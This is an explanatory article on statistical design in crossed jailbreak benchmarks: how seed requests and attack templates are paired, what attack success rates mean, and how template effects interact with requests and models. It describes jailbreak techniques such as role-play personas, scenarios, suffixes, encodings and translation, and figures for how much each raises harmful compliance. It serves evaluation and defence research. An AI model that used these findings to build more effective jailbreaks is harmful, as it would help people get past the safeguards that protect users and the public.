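# Factorial designs for red-teaming datasets and their hidden confounds

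## What is a crossed red-teaming dataset?

A crossed red-teaming dataset is a collection of prompts for testing whether an AI language model will help with something harmful. Its makers pair every harmful request on one list with every attack technique on another, so fifty requests and forty techniques give 2,000 prompts. They then send the prompts to a model and count how often it complies. Many of the published figures on how easily language models fail come from benchmarks of this type. Researchers use those figures both as scores for models and as evidence about which kinds of attack work.

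### Basic terms

Red teaming means testing a system by acting as its adversary. The US military formally used the term as early as the 1960s, when it modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). A 2023 US executive order broadly defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". In the industry exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, some red teams were subject experts with few limits on their time, some were crowdworkers with a deadline, and some were other language models. A crossed dataset is narrower than any of these, because it is a fixed set of prompts that a tester can run again on the next model.

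Developers train most of the widely used models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past that refusal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe the typical jailbreak as a plain harmful request plus a transformation of it. The seed request is the plain part, such as a direct request for a fraudulent email. The template is the transformation, a text or procedure that a tester can apply to many seed requests. Some templates wrap the request in a role-playing story. Others put it into a cipher, translate it into another language or add reasons why the model should help.

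After the model replies, a person or model called the judge decides whether the attack worked. Some judges check only whether the model refused, while others consider whether the answer would help an attacker.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful, but Chouldechova and colleagues point out that published rates usually describe the share of goals (seed requests) achieved, not the share of attacks that succeeded. Suppose a tester applies five templates to each of ten requests, and each request gets through under exactly one template. Ten of the 50 attacks succeeded (20 per cent), but all ten requests succeeded once (100 per cent). Papers may report either figure as the attack success rate, so readers need to know whether the rate is per attack or per request.

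A success rate also needs a baseline, which is the model's behaviour on the seed requests without any template. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) reports that GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to one of 32 requests in plain form and to 30 under the strongest attack it tested. Without the plain-form result, the high success rate could just mean that GPT-4 would have answered such requests anyway.

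### Factors, levels and cells

The word "crossed" comes from the statistics of experiments, where a factor is something the experimenter varies and a level is one of its values. In a red-teaming dataset, the template is one factor, with each individual template as a level, and the seed request is another. The model under test is often a third. Two factors are crossed when every level of one is paired with every level of the other, and statisticians call the result a factorial design. Each combination of a template and a request is called a cell.

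The grid below crosses three types of template with three types of request and adds a baseline row. Each cell gives the number of harmful responses in ten tries, using invented figures.

| | Fraud request | Malware request | Harassment request | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No template (baseline) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Role-play | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Encoding | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Translation | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

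Each row's average shows how well a template does over these three requests, and each column's average shows how readily the model answers a request. Role-play averages five successes and the baseline averages one, so role-play adds four. This average gain over a stated set of requests is the template's main effect. In these invented figures, role-play adds exactly four for every request, but real figures are usually less tidy.

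The alternative to crossing is nesting, in which each level of one factor has its own separate levels of the other. Datasets that pool attacks from many sources tend to be nested. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia et al., 2025) pooled more than a dozen public sets of attacks to test guardrails, the external filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. One set holds 18 role-play prompts and another holds 1,600 machine-generated attacks, and each set has its own subject matter. If a guardrail catches a larger share of one set than of the other, the reason may be the style of attack or the topic, and which one it is can't be determined from the pooled data alone.

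### Reasons for crossing

In a crossed dataset, each response counts toward two averages, one for its template and one for its request. The nine template cells in the grid yield 90 responses, with 30 behind each template's average and 30 behind each request's. Testing templates and requests in separate experiments would take 180 responses to get 30 behind every average. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) repeated the same templates and requests across many of their prompts. For each model, they could therefore fit a single equation that estimated both how strong each template was and how hard each request was to refuse.

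A more important reason is control. If a malware request in cipher succeeds and a fraud request inside a role-play fails, we can't conclude anything about ciphers, because the request changed along with the template. Sending the same request under both templates rules out the request as the cause of the difference. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) also controlled for grammatical form by rewriting all their seed requests as plain commands before applying any transformation. They had noticed that one popular earlier dataset contained only commands, and that other researchers had found that models responded differently when the same request was phrased as a question.

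Crossing also takes little work. To add a good seed request, someone has to write it, check that it is really harmful and make sure it does not duplicate another. A template, once written, can be applied to the whole list with almost no extra effort. Adding one template to a list of 440 requests produces 440 new prompts, although the number of distinct requests stays the same.

A crossed dataset assumes that the type of attack and the type of harm are separate dimensions. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) call hazards and attacks "complementary and orthogonal", meaning that one attack can serve for every hazard and one hazard can be tested with many attacks. This is mostly unobjectionable as a rule for building prompts, since a cipher will encode any sentence. But readers may also take a template's average score to mean that a template which works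 on fraud will work about as well on malware. That is a claim about how models behave, and building a full grid doesn't make it true.

### How the practice developed

An earlier red-teaming dataset, released by Anthropic in 2022, contains 38,961 attacks in which crowdworkers conversed with a model and tried to get harmful replies from it. The attacks were organic, meaning that each person developed the aim and the wording together. Building a crossed dataset from them requires first separating the aim from the wording.

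In July 2023, Wei and colleagues crossed 32 requests with 30 methods of making them, including the plain request as a control. They adapted 16 requests from the Anthropic transcripts and took the other 16 from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, so all 32 asked for things the developers considered harmful. They built most of the methods from their own hypotheses about why safety training fails, and took four from a website where users shared and voted on jailbreaks. They also added one harmless request as a check and tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, so the full grid comes to 30 × 33 × 3 = 2,970, the number of samples they report. The grid was complete except that an attack that rewrites the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, had no equivalent on Claude. A second list of 317 requests, generated by GPT-4, was tested with only the three most successful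 attacks.

A month later, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) built a much larger grid in *Do Anything Now*, using templates collected from users rather than derived from theory. They gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, and grouped them into families by similarity. They took five prompts from each of the eleven main families: the earliest, the latest, the one closest to the rest and two at random. For the requests, they had GPT-4 write 30 questions on each of 13 subjects that OpenAI's usage policy ruled out, then checked the questions by hand. They paired every template with every question and repeated each pairing five times, which gave 55 × 390 × 5 = 107,250 samples. The total is large, but it comes from only 55 templates and 390 questions. They also ran the questions without templates as a baseline.

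Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built *HarmBench* to make results comparable between papers, which had used different requests, judges and even response lengths. Several of them wrote its 510 harmful requests by hand, 400 of them text-only, guided by a summary of four companies' usage policies. They then compared 18 attack methods on 33 models. Most of these methods are search procedures that compose new text to suit the request or the model, so they are not templates in the strict sense. The most relevant method here, Human Jailbreaks, inserts the requests into a fixed set of templates from the collection of Shen and colleagues. This grid was far from full. Chang and colleagues worked with 1,212 of its prompts, which combine 300 requests with 91 templates.

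Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) focused mainly on the judge in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. They suspected that many reported successes were answers of no practical use, so they designed a judge that gives a high score only to specific, convincing information. Of their 313 requests, 70 per cent were new, and about a tenth each came from Shen and colleagues and from AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful instructions. They tested all 313 requests with 37 attacks on three models, which gives 11,581 cells per model. The human-graded part of the study used 17 attacks from social media and earlier papers, 60 requests and four models. Only 1,361 of the 4,080 possible combinations were graded before the money for labelling ran out.

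SORRY-Bench, from June 2024, has the most regular structure of the five. Xie and colleagues sorted harmful requests into 44 categories of ten, drawing on ten earlier datasets and writing new requests where a category had too few. They then reworded each of the 440 requests in 20 ways taken from previous studies, including slang, misspelling, persuasion, encoding and translation. Every request appears in all 20 versions, which adds 8,800 prompts to the original 440.

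These datasets are not independent. HarmBench reuses the templates of Shen and colleagues, and StrongREJECT reuses their questions and the attacks of Wei and colleagues. When the same templates prove strong in two of these benchmarks, part of the agreement may come from shared material. SORRY-Bench's requests are borrowed less directly, and only 26 of the 440 are identical to earlier ones.

The results from 2023 and 2024 measure models that developers have long since replaced, such as GPT-3.5, early versions of GPT-4 and Llama 2. But the method and much of the material are still in use in 2026. The MLCommons benchmark, released that October, crosses attacks with hazards on current open-weight models. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tests eight jailbreak methods on the same 50 AdvBench requests and three models, with plain requests as a baseline. Chang and colleagues took some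 of their prompts from HarmBench, StrongREJECT and SORRY-Bench.

*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a system for re-implementing published attacks in a common test set-up, describes a move from hand-written templates to more structured mechanisms. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), for instance, crosses 100 HarmBench requests with three templates that instruct a second language model to write the attack and revise it in response to the target's replies. Each template stays the same across requests, but the wording that reaches the target varies, which makes it harder to say exactly what the experimenter has held constant.

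### Three uses of crossed data

How much these grids can show depends on what someone wants to learn from them. The least demanding use is to find failures. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this kind of red teaming as an "existence proof". A single harmful response shows that such a response is possible. The judge has to be right about that response, but it doesn't matter how the tester chose the template or whether half the grid is empty.

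Ranking models also requires an estimand, the real-world quantity that the measured rate stands in for, such as a model's failure rate under the attacks its users are likely to try. HarmBench ranks both models and attacks by their average success rates, and an average is only as meaningful as the mixture of requests and templates behind it. The judge's errors also have to fall evenly across the models. If a judge overcounts successful attacks to the same degree for every model, the rates will be too high, but the ranking may well still be correct.

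The most ambitious use of a crossed dataset is to explain what causes failures, and it needs the strongest assumptions. Wei and colleagues proposed that some attacks work by setting a model's training to follow instructions against its training to be safe, while others present harmful requests in forms that safety training never covered. To conclude from a crossed dataset that role-play makes models fail, a researcher must assume that the role-play caused the failures, rather than the template's length or some other instruction in it. The researcher must also assume that the effect holds for requests outside the dataset, that the templates weren't chosen because they had worked on similar models, and that the judge doesn't grade answers in character more leniently than plain ones. A ranking of models can still be valid despite some of these faults if they affect every model alike. For a causal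 claim, each fault is a possible confound, something that changed along with the role-play and could have produced the effect by itself.

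## What does a template's average success rate mean if its effect depends on the request?

A template's average success rate depends on both the template and the requests it was tested on. If the template raises every request's success rate by the same amount, the choice of requests doesn't change its measured effect. But if it works well on fraud requests and badly on malware requests, its average rises with the share of fraud requests in the dataset. Two teams using different mixes of requests could then rank the same templates in opposite orders, even if neither made a mistake.

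### Splitting a success rate into parts

Statisticians write the success rate in one cell of a crossed dataset as a sum:

success rate = overall mean + template effect + request effect + interaction

The overall mean is the average of all cells in the grid, where each row is a template and each column is a request. A template's effect is its row average minus the overall mean, and a request's effect is its column average minus the overall mean. The interaction is what remains of a cell's value after subtracting the overall mean and both effects. It is zero in every cell when each template adds the same number of points to every request. If the baseline is one of the rows, a template's gain over the baseline is its effect minus the baseline's effect.

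The table below uses invented data for two templates, A and B, and two types of request, X and Y. The last two columns give each template's average success rate for two different mixes of requests.

| | Type X | Type Y | Half X, half Y | 20% X, 80% Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template A | 80% | 20% | 50% | 32% |
| Template B | 30% | 50% | 40% | 46% |

With equal numbers of X and Y requests, the overall mean is 45 per cent. Template A averages 50 per cent, so its effect is +5 points. Type X averages 55 per cent, so its effect is +10 points. Adding both effects to the mean gives a predicted success rate of 60 per cent for A on X requests. The actual rate is 80 per cent, so the interaction is +20 points. The interaction is either +20 or −20 points in each of the four cells, which is four times the size of the template effect.

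In the half-and-half dataset, A leads B by 50 per cent to 40. In a dataset where 80 per cent of the requests are of type Y, B leads A by 46 per cent to 32, although the success rate in every cell is the same. A's lead is 50 points on X requests and −30 points on Y requests. If w is the share of X requests, A's average lead is 50w − 30(1 − w), or 80w − 30. The two templates tie when w is 37.5 per cent, and A leads only above that share.

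So "A is stronger than B" is true or false only for a specified mix of requests. For the same reason, the definition of a main effect has to state the set of requests it covers.

The reversal in the table happens because each template is better than the other on one type of request, which statisticians call a crossover interaction. Other interactions can't reverse a ranking. If A beat B by 40 points on X requests and by 5 points on Y requests, A would lead under any mix, and only the size of its lead would vary. Readers can't detect a crossover from two overall averages, so they need the difference between the templates for each type of request.

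Chance also produces leftovers that look like interactions. If the true success rate in a cell is 50 per cent, the standard error is about 16 percentage points with ten responses and about 11 with 20. In a grid with a single response per cell, such as the one Wei and colleagues built in 2023, a researcher cannot separate luck from interaction within a cell. They can still average over many cells of the same type, but they have to send a particular combination of template and request repeatedly to find out whether the two suit each other.

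### Choosing the mix of requests

Survey researchers face the same problem in conjoint experiments, where respondents choose between profiles, such as invented election candidates, whose attributes are varied at random. They usually summarize the results with the average marginal component effect. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines this as the change in the probability that a profile is chosen when one attribute changes from a reference level to another and the other attributes stay fixed, averaged over the joint distribution of those other attributes.

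The joint distribution is therefore part of the definition. Suppose military service helps candidates from one party much more than candidates from another. Its average effect will then depend on what share of the profiles belongs to each party. If the researcher gives every party an equal share, the result describes a ballot with equal numbers of candidates from each party, which may not resemble any real ballot.

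In a red-teaming dataset, the template corresponds to the attribute that changes in a conjoint study, and the seed request to the rest of the profile. A conjoint researcher has to choose a distribution to randomise the profiles, but the mix of requests in a red-teaming dataset often follows from how someone compiled the list. SORRY-Bench weights its categories equally in a template's average, however common or dangerous each kind of request is. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* samples each category of harm in proportion to its share of HarmBench's text-only requests. Both are sensible ways to get broad coverage, but neither set of proportions is an estimate of what attackers ask for.

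Chouldechova and colleagues set out what a researcher has to specify before a success rate has a definite meaning. They start with a clinical trial in which 65 per cent of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40 per cent on standard care. These figures indisputably describe the patients in the trial. Anyone who concludes that the new treatment is superior is also making a claim about patients outside the trial, and is assuming that three-year survival is the right measure of superiority. Similarly, a researcher who reports success rates of 65 and 40 per cent for two jailbreaks, and concludes that one is more effective, is making a claim about cases beyond those tested and assuming that the reported success rate is the right measure of effectiveness.

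To make those moves explicit, Chouldechova and colleagues define a probabilistic threat model with three components:

- the success criterion, which states exactly which responses count as harmful;
- the goal distribution, which gives the probability of each harmful request that an attacker might want answered; and
- the conditions, which cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints, such as whether the attacker can develop the attack on the target model or has to develop it on a different one.

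The researcher never observes the success criterion or the goal distribution directly, and instead uses a judge as a proxy for the first and a list of seed requests as a proxy for the second. Once the researcher has also chosen a rule for combining repeated attempts, the threat model determines the estimand. For a single attempt with one template, the estimand is the probability that a request drawn from the goal distribution and sent through that template gets a response that meets the success criterion.

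Chouldechova and colleagues then give two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison of success rates meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the two estimands are comparable and that comparing them bears on the claim. Comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another fails this condition, no matter how many patients take part. The second, measurement validity, requires that the measured rates estimate those estimands.

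Both conditions apply to the table of templates A and B. Suppose one team reports A's 50 per cent from the half-and-half dataset, and another reports B's 46 per cent from the dataset that is mostly Y. If each team intends its own mix as the goal distribution, comparing the two figures is incoherent, because they describe success against different sets of goals. If both teams say they are estimating success over the same goal distribution, at least one has a validity problem, because its dataset doesn't represent that distribution. Using a perfect judge or thousands more requests wouldn't fix either problem.

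The framework does not determine which goal distribution is right, and for many purposes nobody knows. A developer might weight requests by how often users send them, or by how much damage an answer would do. A capable attacker might choose the template to suit the request, and then a single template's average success rate is the wrong quantity to estimate. In the invented table, an attacker who used A for X requests and B for Y requests would succeed 65 per cent of the time on an equal mix, well above the average for either template.

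One advantage of crossed datasets is that readers can recalculate the averages with their own weights if the makers publish the result for every cell. Someone who cares mainly about fraud can look at the fraud columns. This works only if the cells are filled and the dataset has a reasonable number of requests of the relevant type.

Averages over templates depend on the mix in the same way. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* proposes a "variant sensitivity measure", which is the gap between the success rates of an attack's best version and its average version, divided by the success rate of the best. One of its two case studies tests an attack that encodes requests with a letter-substitution code. The 36 versions vary in how many letters stay unchanged and how many worked examples the model sees. On Mistral-7B, the best version succeeds on 81 per cent of requests and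 the average version on 16 per cent, for a sensitivity of 0.80. But most of the versions with low averages change many letters. Among the six versions that leave all 26 letters unchanged, which include the best version, the average is about 66 per cent and the sensitivity falls to 0.19. The measure depends on which versions are tried, so a different choice could make the same attack look stable or erratic.

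### Percentage points and log-odds

An interaction can exist on one scale of measurement but not on another. The calculations so far have used percentage points, but statisticians often analyse success rates in log-odds. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A success rate of 50 per cent has log-odds of zero, while rates of 2 and 98 per cent have log-odds of about −3.9 and +3.9.

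Suppose a template adds exactly 2 to the log-odds of success for every request. A request with a baseline success rate of 2 per cent moves from −3.9 to −1.9 in log-odds, which raises its success rate to 13 per cent. A request with a baseline of 40 per cent moves from −0.4 to 1.6, which raises its success rate to 83 per cent. The template therefore adds 11 percentage points for the first request and 43 for the second, so template and request interact strongly in percentage points even though they don't interact in log-odds.

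Template and request can also interact in log-odds when they don't in percentage points. A template that raises every request's success rate by 20 percentage points takes one request from 5 per cent to 25 and another from 40 per cent to 60, but the first gains 1.8 in log-odds and the second only 0.8.

If the model already answered 40 per cent of the fraud requests and 2 per cent of the malware requests without the template, we'd expect a larger gain on fraud even from a template that is equally strong on both. A report that the template "works better" on fraud may therefore be correct as a count of harmful responses, but it is weak evidence that the template has any special connection with fraud.

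The right scale depends on the question. A developer who wants to know how many harmful answers a template will produce should use percentage points, because they convert directly into numbers of responses. Log-odds are usually better for testing whether a template affects the model in the same way across requests, because they account for success rates being limited to between 0 and 100 per cent. Refusal may not be additive on that scale either, so it makes sense to try both.

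Researchers still need to state the mix of requests when they use log-odds. The template that adds 2 to every request's log-odds raises the success rate by an average of 27 percentage points on an equal mix of the two requests above, but by only 11 on a dataset containing only requests with a 2 per cent baseline.

A crossover interaction, where template A beats B on X requests and B beats A on Y requests, persists on any scale that preserves the order of success rates. In log-odds, template A from the invented table leads by 2.2 on X requests and trails by 1.4 on Y requests. Finding that the best template changes between requests is therefore stronger evidence of an interaction than finding that the same template leads by different amounts.

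Log-odds are infinite when the observed rate is zero or 100 per cent, which happens often. In one set of twelve models that Chang and colleagues tested, a model on average refused 11.6 per cent of the jailbreak prompts in all 20 samples and never refused another 8.5 per cent. Researchers can avoid infinite values by fitting a statistical model to the counts of successes and failures, rather than converting each cell's rate separately.

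### Evidence for a request effect

Some requests seem to be harder than others for most models. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) repeatedly sent each of 159 HarmBench requests to a model, with small random changes to the text each time, until it gave a harmful answer or they reached 10,000 attempts. They treated the number of attempts as a measure of the request's difficulty and ranked the requests for each model, with those that never succeeded tied for last place.

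The rankings for most pairs of models had correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 would mean an identical order. Rankings for a version of Llama 3 with an added defence called circuit breaking correlated with those of the other models at only 0.3 to 0.5. The number of attempts was less consistent across models than the order, so a request that was hard for two models could still take far more attempts on one of them.

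These correlations support a request effect that carries over between models, at least among those from 2024. They do not show that it carries over between templates, because all the attempts used the same kind of random change. A request that rarely succeeds when misspelled might often succeed as a role-play. The lower figures for the defended model suggest that a request's difficulty depends partly on the defence, so a request effect measured on one type of safeguard may not hold for another.

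### The study of 150 models

Chang and colleagues give more direct evidence about interactions. They tested whether two models trained in the same way would fail on the same jailbreaks. They started with a public collection of small language models trained on 25 "data recipes", which are particular selections and mixtures of text. Each recipe had three models from separate pretraining runs, which differed in their random starting weights and data order. Chang and colleagues gave two copies of each model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples. This produced 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 models, each with about a billion parameters.

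The study collected 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often the model did not refuse. It then correlated these rates across prompts for pairs of models, correcting for the noise from having only 20 responses per prompt. The correlation was 0.984 for models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 for models from different runs on the same data, and 0.779 for models trained on different data. Which jailbreaks worked therefore depended much more on the individual pretraining run than on the data.

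Any two models will agree to some extent, because all the models tend to fail under the strongest templates and refuse the most blatant requests. To remove this shared part of the agreement, Chang and colleagues used their 1,212 HarmBench prompts, which reuse the same 91 templates. For each model, they fitted the equation at the start of this section without its interaction term. They then subtracted the fitted effects from the observed rates, which left a residual for each prompt that reflects its particular pairing of template and request, and compared these residuals between models.

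| Agreement on the 1,212 prompts | Same pretraining run | Different run, same data | Different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rates | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Residuals after removing both effects | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Removing both effects increases the gap between the first two columns from 0.210 to 0.525. The gap was similar across the data recipes, ranging from 0.472 to 0.598, and was above 0.5 in smaller models with 150 million and 300 million parameters.

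The residuals of two models from the same pretraining run have a correlation of 0.95, the best evidence here that a large part of what the additive equation leaves out is real and repeatable. If the residuals were just sampling noise, they would not correlate between models. The correlation of 0.42 shows that much of this pattern doesn't carry over to a new pretraining run. A template that does unexpectedly well on a given request in one model may do no better than expected on it in another model pretrained separately on the same data.

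The figure of 0.525 is a correlation, so it shows how similar two patterns are, not how large the interaction is. A tiny pattern can be as repeatable as a large one. Chang and colleagues do not report what share of the variance the interaction accounts for, but their correlations imply a rough upper limit. Every model answered the same prompts, so the agreement between two models is roughly an average of their agreement on the fitted effects and their agreement on the residuals, weighted by each part's share of the variance. Models from different runs agree at 0.77 overall and at 0.42 on the residuals. If the residuals made up half of the variance, overall agreement could not exceed 0.71, even with perfect agreement on the template and request effects. The residuals can therefore account for at most about 40 per cent. The correlations set no lower limit, and a share of 5 per cent would also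 fit them.

The true interaction could be larger than the residual. Each request appears in only about four of the 1,212 prompts on average, so the estimate of each request's effect will include some of the interaction.

Another reason for caution is that Chang and colleagues fitted their equation to success rates, not log-odds. A strong template combined with an easy request can't succeed more than 100 per cent of the time, so the additive equation will overestimate that cell and leave a negative residual. Models from the same run have nearly the same template and request effects, so they will share these residuals. Part of the agreement of 0.95 may come from this ceiling rather than from any special match between templates and requests. Fitting the same data in log-odds would help to show how much.

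The measured outcome was also non-refusal, which is broader than harmful compliance, and the judge often mislabeled refusals as compliance. The average non-refusal rate on the jailbreak prompts was 0.528 according to the judge, but 0.278 after a correction based on human labels. Human labels on a smaller sample confirmed that models from the same run agree more than models from different runs, but that sample included only 50 of the HarmBench prompts, too few to estimate effects for 91 templates. If the judge consistently mislabels responses to a particular combination of template and request, the error would look like an interaction.

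### When the best template changes with the model

Chang and colleagues also compared which template was most successful on different models. The same template came first in 67 per cent of pairs of models that differed in post-training seed, which only reorders the examples used in safety training, but in only 27 per cent of pairs that differed in pretraining run.

The top-ranked template among the 91 can change because several are nearly tied, so comparing pairs of templates is more informative. When one template led another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed 25 per cent of the time on a model from a different pretraining run on the same data, and 2 per cent of the time on a model from the same run. Leads of more than 20 points reversed in 9 per cent of comparisons between different runs. The overall order was more stable than these reversals might suggest, since the rankings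 of all 91 templates had a correlation of 0.74 between runs.

These rankings use each template's raw average over its own 5 to 24 prompts, so they mix the template's strength with the difficulty of the requests it happened to be paired with. But every model received the same prompts, so a change in the top-ranked template between models must come from a difference between the models or from sampling noise. The comparison with models from the same run shows that noise accounts for a small part of these changes when the lead is above 10 points.

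The template's effect therefore depends on the model as well as the request, so its average success rate applies only to a stated model and a stated mix of requests. Even the training recipe may not be enough to identify the model, because small numerical differences during training can change which jailbreaks work. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice from its original seed, on different hardware and software from the original. Agreement among the three versions was 0.844, only slightly higher than the 0.814 for runs with different seeds.

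This is a problem for claims such as "role-play is more effective than encoding" when the evidence comes from one version of each model. It is not a problem for someone testing a single deployed model, who only wants the result for that model. The models in this study are very small by the standards of 2026 and share one architecture and one approach to post-training. Larger models with more safety training might respond to templates more consistently, or less. Finding out would require training several copies of a large model, which would be expensive, and Chang and colleagues give the cost as their reason for stopping at a billion parameters.

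### Does trying several templates reveal an interaction?

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* measures the share of requests on which at least one of several templates succeeds, which it calls union coverage. If union coverage is much higher than the best single template's success rate, the paper concludes that the templates are complementary, meaning they succeed on different requests.

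Its three templates call for a role-play, a logical argument or an appeal to authority, and the second model, which writes the attacks, works on each for one to three rounds. On Mistral-7B, the union of the three templates beats the best single template by 19 to 28 percentage points, depending on the number of rounds. On Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model, the margin is 18 to 31 points.

These gains matter to a defender who expects attackers to try more than one approach. They are not evidence of an interaction between template and request, because repeated attempts make at least one success more likely even when the templates are identical. Suppose every template succeeds half the time on every request, so that no template suits any request better than another. Three independent attempts would all fail 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent, of the time. At least one would succeed 87.5 per cent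 of the time, which is 37.5 percentage points more often than a single attempt.

We can apply the same calculation to the study's success rates. The table below compares the observed union with the one we would expect if each template's successes were distributed across requests independently of the others'.

| Model and number of rounds | Best single template | Expected union if independent | Observed union |
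|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, one | 24% | 49% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B, two | 47% | 79% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B, three | 69% | 93% | 88% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, one | 35% | 68% | 66% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, two | 61% | 92% | 88% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, three | 75% | 96% | 93% |

If one template tended to succeed where another failed, the observed union would be higher than the union expected if they were independent. In all six cases it is slightly lower, so the templates' successes overlap a little more than they would by chance, as we'd expect if some requests are easier than others under any template.

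The overlap is greater in the study of letter-substitution codes. Six of its versions leave every letter unchanged and differ only in the number of examples. If their successes were independent, the unions would be 99.9 per cent on Mistral-7B, 95 per cent on Qwen3-0.6B and 49 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B. The observed unions are 95, 83 and 31 per cent. This doesn't rule out an interaction, because differences in request difficulty lower the union and could hide an interaction that raises it. The gap between the union and the best template therefore can't show whether there is an interaction.

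A better control is to use the best template again, as many times as there are templates in the union. Templates A and B from the invented table show how it works, with equal numbers of X and Y requests and two attempts at each request:

- using A twice succeeds at least once on 96 per cent of X requests and 36 per cent of Y requests, an average of 66 per cent;
- using B twice gives an average of 63 per cent; and
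- using A once and B once succeeds on 86 per cent of X requests and 60 per cent of Y requests, an average of 73 per cent.

A single attempt with A succeeds 50 per cent of the time, so the mixed pair gains 23 points over the best single template. Sixteen of those points come from having a second attempt, and the other seven come from the interaction. If A were at least as good as B on every request, replacing one of A's attempts with B could never help. So if a mixture of templates beats the same number of attempts with the best one by more than chance would explain, some other template must be better for at least some requests. This conclusion holds in both percentage points and log-odds, because it depends only on which template is better for each request.

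The test can miss an interaction when two templates have very different patterns of success but one succeeds more often on every request, because a mixture would then do no better than repeating the stronger template. The attempts also have to be separate samples. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, repeating the prompt adds nothing, so the control should use rewordings of the best template. Otherwise, any small change in wording could be mistaken for a new kind of attack.

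Chouldechova and colleagues recommend a related control for studies that count a request as broken if any one of many attempts succeeds. They argue that a new jailbreak should have to beat the plain request sent the same number of times, which tests whether the template adds anything beyond repeated attempts. Testing for complementarity requires repeating the best template instead, to see whether using different templates works better than retrying one.

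To measure the interaction, a researcher would have to repeat every cell, as Chang and colleagues did, and compare the leftover variation with what sampling noise would produce. For the three templates and 100 requests in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, 20 repetitions would mean 6,000 attacks per model for each number of rounds, instead of 300. That would take a lot of computation when a second model has to write and revise each attack, but it would give the success rate in each cell to within about 11 points and show directly which templates suit which requests.

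## What inside a template produces its effect?

A template changes several things about a prompt at once. A role-play template may give the model a persona, describe a situation, state a reason for the request and specify the format of the answer. It also makes the prompt much longer. Other templates change the language or the system message. If 20 per cent of plain requests succeed and 70 per cent succeed inside the template, the whole template raised the success rate by 50 percentage points, but we can't tell from this which part mattered or whether any part would have worked alone.

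Experimenters call a template that combines several ingredients a bundled treatment. Sometimes a tester wants to measure the effect of the whole bundle. Someone who copies a template from a website sends all of it, so a developer can count how often it succeeds without testing each ingredient separately. But to say that role-play makes models fail is to attribute the whole effect to one ingredient. Adding more requests to the dataset can't test that claim, because every request receives the same bundle.

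Even parts of a template that look incidental can affect refusals. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) examined false refusals, in which a model declines a harmless task. When the task was to judge how offensive a text was, models tended to refuse more often if the instructions did not require them to choose an answer. The wording made almost no difference on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Many attack templates also specify the form of the answer, so some of the success credited to a persona or a story may come from that instruction.

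### A role-play template taken apart

One way to separate the parts is to build a second factorial design inside the template. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, wrote four role-play templates and divided each into three parts:

- a persona, which tells the model who it is and what its assignment is;
- a scenario, which presents the request as part of a situation; and
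- a suffix, which contains the task, the rules and the output instructions.

They tested all eight combinations of these parts, from the plain request to the full template, on four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Using 457 requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, they collected 8 × 4 × 4 × 457 = 58,496 responses. A judge sorted these into refusals, harmful compliance (concrete help towards a harmful goal) and everything else.

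In the first three models, harmful compliance averaged 13.9 per cent for plain requests and 80.2 per cent with the full template. The table shows how many percentage points each part added in those models, depending on what the prompt already contained.

| Part added | To the plain request | To one other part | To both other parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | +3.7 | +31.2 (scenario), +24.5 (suffix) | +14.4 |
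| Scenario | +5.4 | +32.9 (persona), +39.4 (suffix) | +29.3 |
| Suffix | +12.5 | +33.3 (persona), +46.5 (scenario) | +29.7 |

Adding each part alone to the plain request produces gains that total 21.6 points, but the full template adds 66.3. A researcher who tested the parts only in isolation would conclude that each has little effect. Removing one part at a time from the full template produces losses of 14.4, 29.3 and 29.7 points, which total more than the template's whole effect. Both sets of figures are correct because each part's effect depends on what else is in the prompt. The persona's effect, for example, has no definite size unless the rest of the prompt is specified.

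Across all four models, adding the scenario to the suffix raised harmful compliance by 38.4 points, and adding the suffix to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Adding the persona to both raised it by another 12.4. Chowdhury and colleagues also calculated the interaction between scenario and suffix, which is how much more the scenario adds when the suffix is present than when it is absent. The interaction was +35.0 points without the persona, so the two parts reinforced each other, but −9.2 with it, meaning the scenario added slightly less when the suffix was present.

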